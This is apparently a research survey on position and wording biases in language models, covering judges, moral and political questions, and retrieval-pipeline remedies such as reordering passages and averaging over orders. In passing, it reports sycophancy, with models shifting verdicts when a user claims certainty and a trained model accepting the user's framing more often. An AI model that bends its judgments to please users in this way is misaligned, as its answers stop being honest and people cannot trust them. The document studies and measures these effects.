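Some flips in *Tampered ML* may reflect reasonable doubt. A check by people with graduate training in machine learning suggests that about 86% of the planted flaws are real and serious enough to make the proposal worse. Many of the other changes were defensible alternatives.

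### Are flips limited to close candidates?

A common explanation is that order matters when two candidates are about equally good. This would make flips less worrying, since choosing the worse of two similar candidates does little harm. Shi and colleagues found that judges were more consistent when one candidate model was much better than the other. A 2026 survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, repeats the conclusion that position bias is greatest when the gap in quality is small.

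But part of the relationship between consistency and the gap is arithmetic, because Shi and colleagues calculated both from the same verdicts. They counted a flip as half a win for each side and defined the gap as the distance between a candidate's win rate and 50%. If W and L are the candidate's shares of consistent wins and losses, the gap is |W − L|/2. Consistency is at least W + L, so it is at least twice the gap. A gap of 40 points therefore guarantees consistency of 80% or more, whatever caused the flips. The rest of the relationship could be real, since the formula allows a judge to be consistent even when the gap is small.

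*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models the probability that a judge picks the first answer as a function of the quality gap plus the position bias, both measured in log-odds. If the verdicts before and after the swap are independent, the model implies the flip rates below. The biased judge in the last column picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time.

| Chance of picking the better answer without position bias | Flip rate without position bias | Flip rate of the biased judge |
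|---|---|---|
| 50% (equal answers) | 50% | 82% |
| 90% | 18% | 50% |
| 98.8% | 2% | 10% |

Flips become rarer as the gap between the candidates grows, but a strong bias can make them common even when the candidates aren't close. The biased judge flips half the time on a pair that it would get right nine times out of ten without the bias. Real judges can be even more biased. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, one of the 18 judges that Liu and colleagues examined, picked the first answer in more than 99% of its judgments when it saw the same pairs in both orders.

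Including position improved the model's predictions on all four datasets. On MT-Bench, it also moved GPT-4 above claude-v1 into first place, which matches the ranking from human votes. But the model gives each judge a single position bias, so it can't represent the change of direction between excellent and weak résumés. The two options in that experiment were always close in quality, which can explain why position could affect the choice, but not why the favoured position depended on how good the options were.

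If flips occur only where a judge is undecided, the judge should also be less certain about the pairs that flip. Shaik and colleagues tested how well low certainty predicts a flip, measuring certainty by the gap between the judge's scores for the two verdicts in one order. Given a random pair that flips and a random pair that doesn't, this method ranked the flipping pair as riskier 74% of the time for Qwen3-8B but only 52% for Llama-3.1-8B, where guessing would score 50%. A predictor trained on the judges' hidden states just before the verdict scored 85% and 62%. Even where certainty predicts flips poorly, the flips may still occur between answers that are close in quality, because a strong position bias can make a judge look certain about two equal answers.

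Judges can also ignore position when two candidates are identical. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), judges that could declare a tie always did when both answers were the same plain text. Their order effects appeared when one answer displayed citations and the other did not. Identical texts are easy to recognise, though, so this doesn't show how the judges would treat two different answers of equal merit.

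GPT-5.4 flipped four times as often on the stories as on the research proposals, even though the texts in a pair were nearly identical in both benchmarks. This suggests that similar wording is not the main cause of flips. One likely reason for the difference is that a planted flaw in a proposal gives the judge a clear reason to choose, while a light edit to a story may not. GPT-5.4 also used its highest reasoning setting for the proposals, and may have used a lower one for the stories.

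A better test would make one answer worse in small steps that people had rated independently, and compare the flip rate at each step with the flip rate for identical repeats. It would also need to vary the overall quality of the pair, since in the résumé results two excellent candidates and two weak ones can produce opposite biases.

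## Do order and wording change moral and political judgments?

Order and wording can both change a model's moral and political judgments, especially when the question is a close call for the model. Reversing two options changed a small model's choice in 14.3% of ambiguous moral scenarios. When frontier models judged mostly clear-cut cases, order shifted their answers by only 2.1 points on average. Wording tends to have a larger effect than order, although part of that effect is instability that would appear with any paraphrase.

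### Keeping wording and order apart

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the best-known demonstration of a framing effect in 1981. They asked people to imagine a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. Another group chose between 400 certain deaths and a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. Both groups had the same options, worded differently, but 72% of the first group chose the certain outcome and only 22% of the second did.

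An experimenter who gives this problem to a language model has to vary the order as well, because one option must come first. Suppose a model chooses the certain option at these rates (the figures are invented):

| | Certain option first | Certain option second |
|---|---|---|
| **"Saved" wording** | 80% | 60% |
| **"Die" wording** | 40% | 20% |

The "saved" wording raises the rate from 30% to 70% when averaged over both orders, a framing effect of 40 points. Coming first raises it from 40% to 60% when averaged over both wordings, an order effect of 20 points. An experimenter who changed both at once would compare only the top left cell with the bottom right one and report a framing effect of 60 points.

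Models may also prefer particular words. Fitch's test of conflicting documents, in which a source's label outweighed its position, removed this third influence with simple arithmetic. Let e be the model's preference for "Waterfall" over "Agile". It is e₁ when a recent update recommends Waterfall and comes last, and e₂ when that update comes first. When the update recommends Agile instead, the preference is e₃ if it comes last and e₄ if it comes first. Then

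label effect = (e₁ + e₂ − e₃ − e₄)/4 and position effect = (e₁ − e₂ − e₃ + e₄)/4

A general preference for "Waterfall" adds the same amount to all four numbers, so it cancels out of both formulas. The advantage of coming first was larger when the two documents differed only in the recommended word. The choices were between project-management terms, so the relative effects of label and position may be different for moral questions.

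### One dilemma in twelve versions

Yes/no questions are harder to analyse because a model may favour an answer for its wording or position rather than its meaning. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that rephrasing a moral question could change a model's decision even when the physical action stayed the same. All the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", a

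 yes–no bias that the study did not find in people.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated four things that can influence a model's yes-or-no answer to a moral dilemma: the model's stance on the dilemma, the position of the options, the words "yes" and "no", and whether the answer affirms or denies what the question asks. In an invented dilemma where a doctor can break a hospital rule to save several patients, the model's stance is whether it favors breaking the rule.

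Huang measures stance by asking the model to rate how acceptable each course of action is, rather than asking a yes/no question, in 24 variants that change the scale and wording. If breaking the rule gets an average rating of 7 out of 10 and keeping it gets 5, the stance is 0.7 − 0.5 = +0.2, on a scale from −1 to +1.

The next four versions are yes/no questions. The table shows how often a hypothetical model answers in favour of breaking the rule, which means answering "yes" in the first column and "no" in the second.

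| Options as printed | "Do you approve of breaking the rule?" | "Do you oppose breaking the rule?" |
|---|---|---|
| yes, no | 40% | 80% |
| no, yes | 60% | 60% |

The average is 60%, which matches the stance of +0.2 (a rate of 50% would be neutral). Subtracting the second column from the first gives −0.40 when "yes" comes first and 0 when "no" comes first. Half the sum of these differences is the word effect, −0.20, a pull towards "no". Subtracting the second difference from the first and halving the result gives the position effect, also −0.20, a pull towards whichever option comes second. The two pulls cancel when "no" comes first, so anyone who tested only that order would think the model was consistent.

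The word effect still mixes two things, since "yes" is both a word and an affirmative verdict. Huang therefore replaces the words with letters, which gives eight more versions:

| Letters as printed | "Do you approve…?" | "Do you oppose…?" |
|---|---|---|
| A = yes, B = no | 75% | 45% |
| B = no, A = yes | 85% | 35% |
| B = yes, A = no | 65% | 55% |
| A = no, B = yes | 75% | 45% |

Each letter and each position now stands for "yes" as often as for "no", so their effects cancel within each column. The columns average 75% and 45%. Huang calls the difference, +0.30, verdict attachment. This model tends to answer "yes" whether that means approving or opposing. Regrouping the same eight numbers gives a preference of 0.10 for the letter A and 0.10 for the second option.

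### Two kinds of yes–no bias

Huang used 20 published dilemmas on topics such as sacrificing one person for others, redistribution and assisted dying. Ten models answered them in 23 reasoning settings, with 1.35 million requests in total. The ordinary contrast in this table is the difference between the "approve" and "oppose" questions when "yes" comes first. It equals the sum of the word and position effects, apart from rounding.

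| Model, without reasoning | Ordinary contrast | Word | Position | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

The two Claude models favoured the word "no" strongly and the second option less strongly, but showed no clear attachment to either verdict. Luna had the largest verdict attachment of any setting, even though it would pass the usual test of reversing the question. But this result depends on the wording. When Huang replaced the approve/oppose pair with two full questions about the opposite courses of action, Luna's verdict attachment fell to between +0.07 and +0.13, which could be due to chance.

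Indecision is unlikely to explain Sonnet 4.5's result, even though an undecided person could reasonably answer "no" to both "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?". The model's contrast was even larger, at −0.96, in the version with two full questions, where answering "no" twice means rejecting both available courses. GPT-5.4 mini was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis but showed almost no word effect, so indecision doesn't have to produce one.

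Close calls do leave more room for bias. Huang models the probability of favouring an action as

p = σ((θ ± m)/s)

where θ is the stance, m is the push from the question's form, and s is how gradually the model moves from one verdict to the other as its stance changes. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. If m and s are both 0.2, the push moves a model with a neutral stance between 27% and 73%. With a stance of 0.8, the same push moves it only between 95% and 99%.

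An average effect near zero can mean that a model resists the push, or only that the dilemmas were easy for it. GPT-5.4 mini's small effect is good evidence of resistance because nearly all the dilemmas were close calls for it. Only three were close calls for Gemini 3 Flash, and the fitted model suggests that two large pushes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out in its average.

Reasoning helped unevenly. It moved Sonnet 4.5's ordinary contrast 0.70 closer to zero. Luna's contrast stayed the same, but its verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.22, an improvement the usual test would not detect. In Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly removed the position effect but left the word effect in place.

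### Reordering options on questions of value

Many moral tests ask a model to choose between two actions instead of answering yes or no. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) gave 680 ambiguous scenarios to Gemma 4 E4B, a small model, with the two actions in both orders. The model's choice changed with the order in 14.3% of the scenarios. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because the model sampled its answers with some randomness and the published comparison doesn't show how often its choice changes when the same prompt is repeated.

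Larger models can be less stable when the question is about themselves. Yazan (2026), in *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, asked four models which of two qualities a future update should improve, using all 496 pairs of 32 qualities such as honesty, fairness and pride. Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B reversed their choice on nearly half of the pairs where they had made a clear choice each time. Yazan doesn't report this problem for the other two models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemma 4 31B. Yazan ran all four with reasoning turned off and told them there was no right answer, which gave them little to reason about.

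By contrast, an audit of frontier models found that order had little effect. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, asked models whether the narrator of a short story had acted wrongly or acceptably. Listing a verdict first raised its share of the answers by only 2.1 percentage points. In 82.7% of story-model pairs, the model gave the same answer in all 33 tries, 12 of which used the reverse order.

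Most of these stories were easy to judge, which probably explains much of the difference. In one, someone pours water on an open wound to clean it. GPT-5-mini was an exception to the small effects when it had to restate a verdict after a follow-up message. It favoured the first option by 15.8 points when it replied freely and the last by 23.3 points when it had to answer yes or no. So the direction of a model's position bias can depend on the form of the answer.

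The same audit also found a yes–no bias of at most 6.6 points before any pushback from the user, far less than Huang found for Haiku 4.5, although both studies tested that model. The audit used easier cases, and its models had already given a verdict earlier in the conversation, which they tended to stick to. The bias grew under pressure: when a user claimed to be certain of the opposite verdict, Sonnet 4.6's bias moved 26.4 points towards "no". That figure is the sum of the changes under both phrasings of the question, which averaged about 13 points each.

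In 2024, Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Moritz Hardt and Celestine Mendler-Dünner gave 43 models questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs. Here too, the answers depended heavily on the order and labels of the options, and the models tended to choose the one labelled A. When the order was randomised, the models chose each option about equally often. Other researchers had used surveys to infer models' political opinions, so some apparent leanings may have come from how the options were ordered and labelled.

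Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' moral judgments. They concluded that earlier findings about those judgments did not hold up.

Those models are now old, and the census questions were mostly about people's circumstances, not their politics. Huang's dilemmas on taxes, redistribution and assisted dying are closer to political questions and were tested on newer models. In the yes/no versions, both Gemini models favoured the first option, while the Claude models with a sizeable position effect favoured the last. If a pollster used the same order for every model, that order would therefore favour different answers in different models.

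### When new wording brings in a value

In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of rewording decisions in moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles. They described the situation in terms that stressed a certain value, presented one option's consequences as immediate and the other's as long-term, or described one option more vividly. Each rewording favoured the option the model had initially rejected.

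Hwang and colleagues found that framing changed 28.6% of decisions, but plain paraphrases also changed roughly 18% on average. The table shows both percentages, averaged over three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

| Type of frame | Moral dilemmas, framed | Moral dilemmas, paraphrased | All decisions, framed | All decisions, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stresses a value | 38.0 | 13.3 | 41.1 | 20.3 |
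| Immediate or long-term | 15.8 | 14.0 | 30.4 | 19.7 |
| More vivid | 11.7 | 10.2 | 13.3 | 14.6 |

On moral dilemmas, only frames that stressed a value had much more effect than a paraphrase. Vividness made almost no difference. The time frames had their largest effect in medical triage, where they changed 63% of decisions, while paraphrases changed 26%. A doctor would also consider how soon a patient will be harmed, so some of those changes may be reasonable responses to what looks like new information.

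The value frames, too, may change the facts as well as the wording. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" became "a contested idea raising an open debate". Someone who read only the second description would have less reason to think the post was harmful. The disease problem is a purer test of wording, because anyone can calculate that 200 saved out of 600 means 400 deaths. Hwang and colleagues checked that the facts stayed the same, and their automated ratings agreed fairly well with human ones, but people may disagree about whether "harmful" is a fact or an evaluation.

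### Acting and leaving things alone

Another kind of rewording changes what happens if the model doesn't intervene. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, describe a badly injured deer that a friend could put down. In one version, the friend waits for an instruction, and the question is whether to have the friend do it. In the other, the friend is about to do it, and the question is whether to stop them. Someone with a consistent view on whether the deer should die would answer "yes" to one question and "no" to the other. Lee and colleagues count "no" to both as omission bias, because the model chooses not to intervene even though the deer lives in the first version and dies in the second.

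Eight mostly older models did this in 6.3% to 55.0% of 218 scenarios. Within each family, larger models had lower rates. For example, the rate fell from 49.1% for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to 11.0% for the 70-billion-parameter version. The rates would be lower for ordinary moral questions, because the researchers selected scenarios on which simulated followers of five ethical theories disagreed. The average rate was about 30% on these scenarios and 17% on a random sample.

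Huang's results suggest another explanation for part of this. Inaction always means answering "no" in this test, so a model biased towards that word would seem to prefer inaction. Asking "Will you let your friend go ahead?" in some versions would separate the two. A preference for inaction can also be consistent, since some ethical theories treat causing a death and allowing one as morally different, even when the outcome is the same.

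People often prefer inaction too, but Cheung and colleagues found that models prefer it more strongly. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models also showed both biases in more naturalistic dilemmas, where people showed neither. *A moral Turing test* reports that two older models, both versions of GPT-3.5, judged personal and impersonal dilemmas differently, as people do. People are less willing to push someone onto the tracks to stop a trolley than to sacrifice one person in a less direct way. Those are different acts, so the difference in judgment isn't purely an effect of wording.

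### Steadier about order, easier to lead

Order and wording effects seem to have different causes, because training can reduce one without reducing the other. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found this when they trained Gemma 4 E4B to argue better about moral dilemmas. They took 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and used a logic program to check that no course of action could satisfy both competing duties. The model wrote eight arguments for each prompt, then judged every pair in both orders. If the winner changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Better arguments earned a higher reward.

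The training therefore rewarded the quality of arguments, not consistent moral choices. Consistency improved anyway, but several other measures did not:

| Measure | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that changed with option order | 14.3 | 6.6 |
| Advice that accepted the user's framing | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Conflicts in which the model sided with whoever was telling the story | 45.3 | 44.0 |
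| Fables whose moral the model identified correctly | 56.5 | 53.4 |

The model scored its own advice for the second row. A larger model scored the same advice and found an increase of 4.3 points, so the rise doesn't depend on the trained model's own standards. The model also learned to hedge much less, which helps explain both changes. It committed to one option in either order, and it was more willing to give a verdict on the user's terms.

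Examples in the prompt had a similar but stronger effect on the untrained model. With four selected examples, only 2.1% of its choices changed with order, but it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of cases. However, these examples reduced how often it sided with the storyteller to 26.8%, so greater consistency doesn't make every other measure worse.

A model that always agreed with the user would pass an order test, because swapping the options doesn't change the user's opinion. The improvement also didn't extend to judging other people's arguments. Swapping the arguments changed the trained model's preference on 38.5% of pairs, up from about 30% before training.

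### Does an unstable answer mean that there is no value behind it?

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) give grounds for thinking that order and wording change moral judgments. They argue that a model can't be weighing moral values unless its choices fit some ranking of them. This requires the choices to be transitive, meaning that if the model judges cruelty worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty worse than disrespect for something sacred, it must also judge cruelty worse than the disrespect.

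In one study, five models judged which of two wrongs was worse, using violations of seven moral principles at six levels of severity. Each model had one set of comparisons per severity level, making 30 sets, and each set was run in two orders. In 26 of the 30, reversing the order changed how the principles ranked or whether the answers produced a ranking at all. Physical harm fell from the top of one of Grok's rankings to second from the bottom. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, with the same result in both orders for three of its six sets.

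Averaging hid this instability. When the researchers combined all the sets, four of the five models seemed to share nearly the same ranking, with physical harm the worst and disloyalty the least bad. For three of them, that ranking matched none of those in the separate sets. An invented example with three wrongs, A, B and C, shows how this can happen:

| How often the model calls | In one order | In the other order | Average |
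|---|---|---|---|
| A worse than B | 90% | 45% | 67.5% |
| B worse than C | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| A worse than C | 40% | 90% | 65% |

In the first order, A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so there is no consistent ranking. In the second order, all three results reverse. The averages rank A first, B second and C third, but the model followed that ranking in neither order.

The figure of 26 out of 30 may make the models look worse than they are, because a ranking counts as new even if only two neighbouring principles swap places. The models also had to choose without reasoning, and the test used only the probabilities of their first word. People's moral choices show similar reversals, as Wasson and colleagues acknowledge, and few would conclude from the disease problem that people don't value human life.

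The other reading is that a model can have a fairly stable moral stance that a single question measures badly. Huang asked models to say in their own words what they would do, without giving them options, and had other models record the decision. The responding models committed to a course of action in 97.5% of replies. Their decisions agreed well with the separate acceptability ratings, with a median correlation of 0.87 across 21 settings. They agreed equally well with yes/no answers averaged over the different versions of the question. Averaging can't easily explain why one way of asking predicts the answers to another, even though it can create a false ranking, as in the example above. However, the correlation covers only 18 dilemmas, and agreement on the clear ones could keep it high even if answers to the close ones were nearly random.

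In Yazan's results, two of the models reversed nearly half of their clear choices between qualities, yet the overall rankings changed little when Yazan varied the cost of an improvement, who would receive it or who would choose it. Honesty came first on average and pride last. But Yazan counted each reversed pair as a tie, so those two models' rankings depend mainly on the pairs that did not reverse. Those rankings are better evidence of broad preferences than of how either model would choose between two similar qualities.

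The disagreement is partly about what it means to hold a value. Huang's results suggest that many current models hold some values, if that means showing a tendency however the question is asked. But most of the models that Wasson and colleagues tested did not make the same trade-off between two values each time, so they fall short if holding a value requires that consistency. Repeating the test but letting the models reason fully before writing a decision would show whether they lack a ranking of the values or only fail to express it in their first word.

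## What can the builder of a retrieval pipeline do?

A builder who can't change the model can still remove the answer's dependence on order by running the model on the same passages in several orders and combining the results. This multiplies the number of model calls. Changing the prompt or the set of passages takes fewer calls and can raise accuracy or remove misleading repetition, but the answer will still depend on order.

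### Reordering the passages

The remedy that takes the least computation is to put the highest-ranked passages in the positions where the model uses them best, as Cuconasu and colleagues did in one of their arrangements. For Qwen 2.5 7B, they put the top search result last, next to the question. Finding the best positions took 7,500 answers (1,500 questions with the gold passage in each of five positions), but rearranging the passages after that requires no extra model calls.

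On real search results, however, it did not reliably beat random shuffling. The best positions also differ between models, so an arrangement that suits one model may make its replacement perform worse.

A reranker that is itself a language model can have its own order effect. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) placed a relevant passage at each of 20 positions in the list given to a reranker. The standard rerankers did worse when the passage came late. This weakness does the most harm when the first search has ranked a good passage too low, which is also when a reranker is most useful.

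### Where to put the question and instructions

The laboratories give different advice. For inputs of 20,000 tokens or more, Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends putting the documents at the top and the question, instructions and examples below them. An October 2025 version reported that putting the question at the end could improve quality by up to 30%, but the current guide omits this figure. Google's *Long context* also recommends putting the question last in most cases. Google Cloud warns that Gemini 3 may drop restrictions that come too early in a complex request and may stop looking after the first relevant match. It recommends putting the source material first, then the task, then the restrictions.

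OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1*, written for a 2025 model, recommends placing instructions both above and below long documents, or above them if the instructions appear only once. This advice may reflect a real difference between models, so a builder who changes models should test the placement again.

Upgrading the model can also move the instructions, even if the builder doesn't edit the prompt. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, GPT-6.2 and later models receive the contents of the API's top-level instructions field after the rest of the input.

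Published tests of small models support putting the question last. When Ok and Lee moved the passage from the start of the prompt to the end, accuracy fell by 6 to 7 points on two tests with short passages and by 21 to 25 points on two tests with passages roughly three to four times as long. The tests differ in other ways, but placement probably matters more when the documents are long.

Another option is to send the whole prompt twice in one request, so that every token in the second copy can draw on the entire first copy. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tested this on seven models. Without reasoning, repetition clearly raised accuracy in 47 of 70 tests and clearly lowered it in none. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not help. The largest gain came from an artificial task, in which Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had to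 give the 25th name in a list of 50. Its accuracy rose from 21% with one copy of the prompt to 97% with two. When the models reasoned step by step, repetition helped in only 5 of 28 tests and hurt in one.

Repeating the whole prompt doubles its length, so a very long prompt may not fit. Repeating only part of it has had mixed results. In *Asking Again and Again* (2024), repeating the question made no difference. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context* (2025), repeating the task description just before the question recovered some of the accuracy that models lost in long conversations, partly because the models kept to the required answer format. None of these tests counted flips. The first passage comes first in both copies, so repetition may raise accuracy without making the answer less dependent on order.

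Placement also affects the price. Providers can store the processed opening of a prompt and charge less when a later request begins with the same text. Google says this costs about a quarter of the usual price with Gemini Flash. Putting the documents first and the question last lets many questions about the same documents share this saving, but shuffling the documents loses most of it.

### Fewer passages and fewer copies

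Retrieving fewer passages lowers the cost of each call and leaves out many distractors. As Cuconasu and colleagues lengthened the list of search results, the share of questions with at least one relevant passage soon levelled off, while the proportion of results that were relevant kept falling. They concluded that retrieving more than about ten passages isn't worthwhile. In tests with charts, *Who is in the Spotlight* found that an index of position bias rose with the logarithm of the number of retrieved items. If that holds elsewhere, cutting a list from 20 items to 10 reduces the index by as much as cutting it from 10 to 5.

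A limit of ten passages could exclude a second fact that the answer requires, or the only passage that gives a less common view. The limit comes from short factual questions, most of which need only one good passage.

Removing near-duplicates also requires no calls to a language model. Software can compare passages for shared runs of words, keep one from each group and record how many outlets carried it. On factual questions, this may change few answers. *CUE-R* (2026) added a copy of a retrieved passage to 60 questions for Qwen3-8B, and at most four answers changed between right and wrong. When the copy came directly after the original, accuracy stayed at 58.3%, because two wrong answers became right and two right answers became wrong. The copy had a clearer effect on which evidence the model used, especially when the copy came first or next to the original.

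Removing copies matters more on contested questions, where repetition has made models favour a claim. But comparing wording misses rewritten versions of the same wire story, which can also sway a model. A stricter rule that keeps only one report per source can discard independent evidence, so removing only copied text is safer.

### Labels and balance

Anthropic recommends wrapping each document in tags that give its source and other details, and OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* suggests something similar. Neither guide reports testing the effect. These labels add a few tokens but no extra model calls. They had more effect than position in Fitch's test, but a model may make little use of a label without a rule for weighing it, so a builder should state how to use the label, for example by telling the model to take current prices from the most recent document.

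Anthropic also suggests having the model copy out relevant quotations before it answers. This places the evidence close to the answer but makes the output longer. If the model fails to quote a relevant passage, that passage may have even less influence than it would have had without this step.

On a contested question, the builder can search separately for each side and include equal numbers of passages. This requires classifying each passage by the side it takes, which may take one model call per passage, though the builder can do it in advance. Equal numbers keep one view from filling the list, but they can create false balance. Suppose 95 of 100 sound studies find that a treatment doesn't work and 5 find that it does. A list with five studies from each side would make the evidence look evenly split.

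When evidence can settle a question, the mix of retrieved passages should reflect the weight of that evidence. Giving each side equal space is easier to defend when people disagree about values. If the builder still uses equal numbers of passages on a factual question, the prompt should at least state the real proportions.

### Choosing passages by their measured influence

Including equal numbers of sources from each side doesn't guarantee equal influence, because the model may favour one side or one position in the context. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues, May 2026) introduces FARO, a method that takes both biases into account.

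They wrote questions with no single correct answer and gave the model two answers to choose from, such as a conservative and a liberal view of animal agriculture. The output bias R is the share of conservative answers minus the share of liberal ones, so it runs from −1 to +1. The bias at position p, written E_p, is the same difference for the passages in that position. The method assumes that

R = L + w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + w_kE_k

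where L is the model's own lean and each weight w_p is the influence of position p. In an invented example with two passages, let L = −0.3, w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 0.2. With a conservative passage first and a liberal one second, R = −0.3 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 0. In the opposite order, R = −0.3 − 0.5 + 0.2 = −0.6. The list contains one passage from each side both times, but only the first order gives balanced answers.

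To estimate the weights, Zhao and colleagues varied the mix of passages at each position and fitted the formula to the model's answers. Five positions with three settings each give 243 combinations, so running them all on 200 political questions takes 48,600 answers per model.

FARO then looks for the most relevant passages that keep the predicted bias between −0.1 and +0.1. It scores each passage at each position by its relevance minus a penalty for pushing R in the unwanted direction, then picks the best arrangement for each question. It repeats this with 81 penalty settings and keeps the most relevant result within the limit. This step took less than half a second in the main tests and needed no model calls. The table shows the measured bias with five passages. In the gender test, the model chose between a man and a woman, and negative values favour men.

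| Model | Political, ordinary retrieval | Political, FARO | Gender, ordinary retrieval | Gender, FARO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.25 | 0.04 | −0.66 | −0.13 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.14 | −0.13 | −0.42 | −0.25 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.37 | 0.08 | −0.50 | −0.15 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.42 | −0.04 | −0.48 | −0.09 |

Counting the tests with two and three passages, the measured bias was within the limit in 17 of 24 settings. FARO's selections lost a modest amount of relevance, scoring at least 0.81 on a scale where 0 is the least relevant selection from the 20 candidate passages and 1 is the most relevant.

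FARO's main failure was with Gemma. On political questions, the formula predicted that the most relevant passages would already meet the limit, so FARO kept them, but the measured bias exceeded the limit. On gender questions with five passages, Gemma refused to answer more than half the time under ordinary retrieval, and the formula predicted its bias poorly. Refusals count as zero, so a model that refused everything would look perfectly balanced. The gender collection was also mostly about men, which left fewer relevant passages about women to choose from.

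The weights depend on the topic as well as the model. Qwen gave fairly even weight to all positions on political questions but favoured later ones on gender questions, so a builder would have to repeat the calibration for each new model or topic. The four models are also small and date from 2024.

Aiming for zero makes sense only because of how the researchers designed these questions. Zhao and colleagues state that equal shares are "not a general requirement" for other questions. If one answer is correct, the method could push the model away from it. The limit applies to the average over all questions, so a system could meet it by favouring one side on taxes and the other on schools.

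### Averaging over orders

When comparing two candidates, the builder can run both orders and average the results. If the model gives candidate A a 90% chance of being better in one order and 40% in the other, the average is 65%. Alternatively, the system can report a tie whenever the two verdicts disagree. This produces a winner less often than averaging but makes the disagreement visible.

*Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* (2024) notes that averaging over all K! possible orders of K items removes order dependence by definition, but the number of model calls soon becomes unmanageable. Three passages require 6 calls, five require 120 and ten require about 3.6 million. Another method requires only K calls because it uses only the rotations, in which the first item repeatedly moves to the end, so that each item occupies every position once.

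In this invented example, a model reads three passages and gives the probability that the answer to a yes/no question is "yes". The first three rows are the rotations of ABC, and the last three are the rotations of ACB.

| Order | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| B, C, A | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| C, A, B | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| A, C, B | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| C, B, A | 0.35 | 0.89 |
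| B, A, C | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| **Average of all six** | **0.55** | **0.90** |

For the first question, a single call can give anything from 0.35 to 0.80, while the average over all six orders is always 0.55. Averaging over rotations alone still leaves the verdict dependent on the initial order. The average is 0.65 starting from ABC and 0.45 starting from ACB, because this model leans towards "yes" when A comes before B, which happens in two of the three rotations of ABC but only one of the three rotations of ACB. Rotations would give the same average as all six orders if each passage's effect depended only on its own position and the effects added up.

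Averaging can't correct an error that every order shares. Suppose all three passages repeat an outdated figure and the correct answer to the second question is "no". Every order gives "yes" with a probability of about 0.90, so the average is also about 0.90.

A random sample of orders avoids the bias of a single set of rotations but adds chance variation. For the first question, the average of four random orders would typically differ from 0.55 by about 0.07, and the average of 25 by about 0.03. Close judgments therefore require averaging over more orders.

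*Hearing the Order* (2025) tested majority voting over different orders of the answer options, using models that answer questions about audio. Voting over rotations of the options gave higher accuracy than using a single order, and voting over every possible order raised it further. Retrieved passages are longer and interact more than answer options, so the gains may differ.

Some current models limit how a builder can combine the results. OpenAI does not provide token probabilities for GPT-6.2, so the system has to count votes or ask the model to write a probability. In the first question above, the vote would be four to two for "yes". Votes work for short answers but not for essays. For ranked lists, *Found in the Middle* (2023) shuffles the input several times and picks the ranking that has the fewest pairs of items in the opposite order from the results, counted across all of them.

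A builder could also sort the passages by a fixed document number before every call. This method would need only one call, and the answer would no longer depend on upload order or search rank. But the numbering is just as arbitrary, so the model's position bias would still affect the answer, and would do so in the same way every time.

### Answering from one passage at a time

If each call contains only one passage, the passages have no order. For each passage, the model either answers the question or replies that the passage doesn't contain an answer, and the system then combines the results. Google's *Prompt design strategies* describes the general technique of running tasks on different parts of the data in parallel and aggregating the responses, but gives no accuracy figures.

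This takes K calls, but each is short. Suppose there are ten passages of 500 tokens each, and the question and instructions take another 250. One ordinary call uses 5,250 input tokens, ten separate calls use 7,500, and ten rotations of the full list use 52,500. Tasks with many targets use more tokens. Google estimates that finding 100 pieces of information with 99% accuracy would probably take 100 requests, each containing the full context.

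A model that reads each passage separately mainly loses the ability to join facts. On a multi-hop question, no single passage contains the answer, so the model should decline every time. It also can't notice that a later document corrects an earlier one, or compare a distractor with the gold passage. A simple vote also counts three copies of one report as three votes.

The system can reduce this loss by extracting facts from each passage instead of answers, then giving all the facts to the model in a final call. The facts still have to appear in some order, but they are shorter than the original passages, so repeating the final call with different orders takes less compute than it would with the passages.

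### An audit for order effects

A team can measure the problem before paying for a remedy. OpenAI recommends fixing the exact model version in production and building a set of tests to rerun after changes, and Google suggests changing the order of a prompt's content to see how the response changes. A basic audit could combine the two:

1. Save about 200 real questions with the passages that the system retrieved for them. Leave out cases in which the order itself carries information, or write the dates on the documents.
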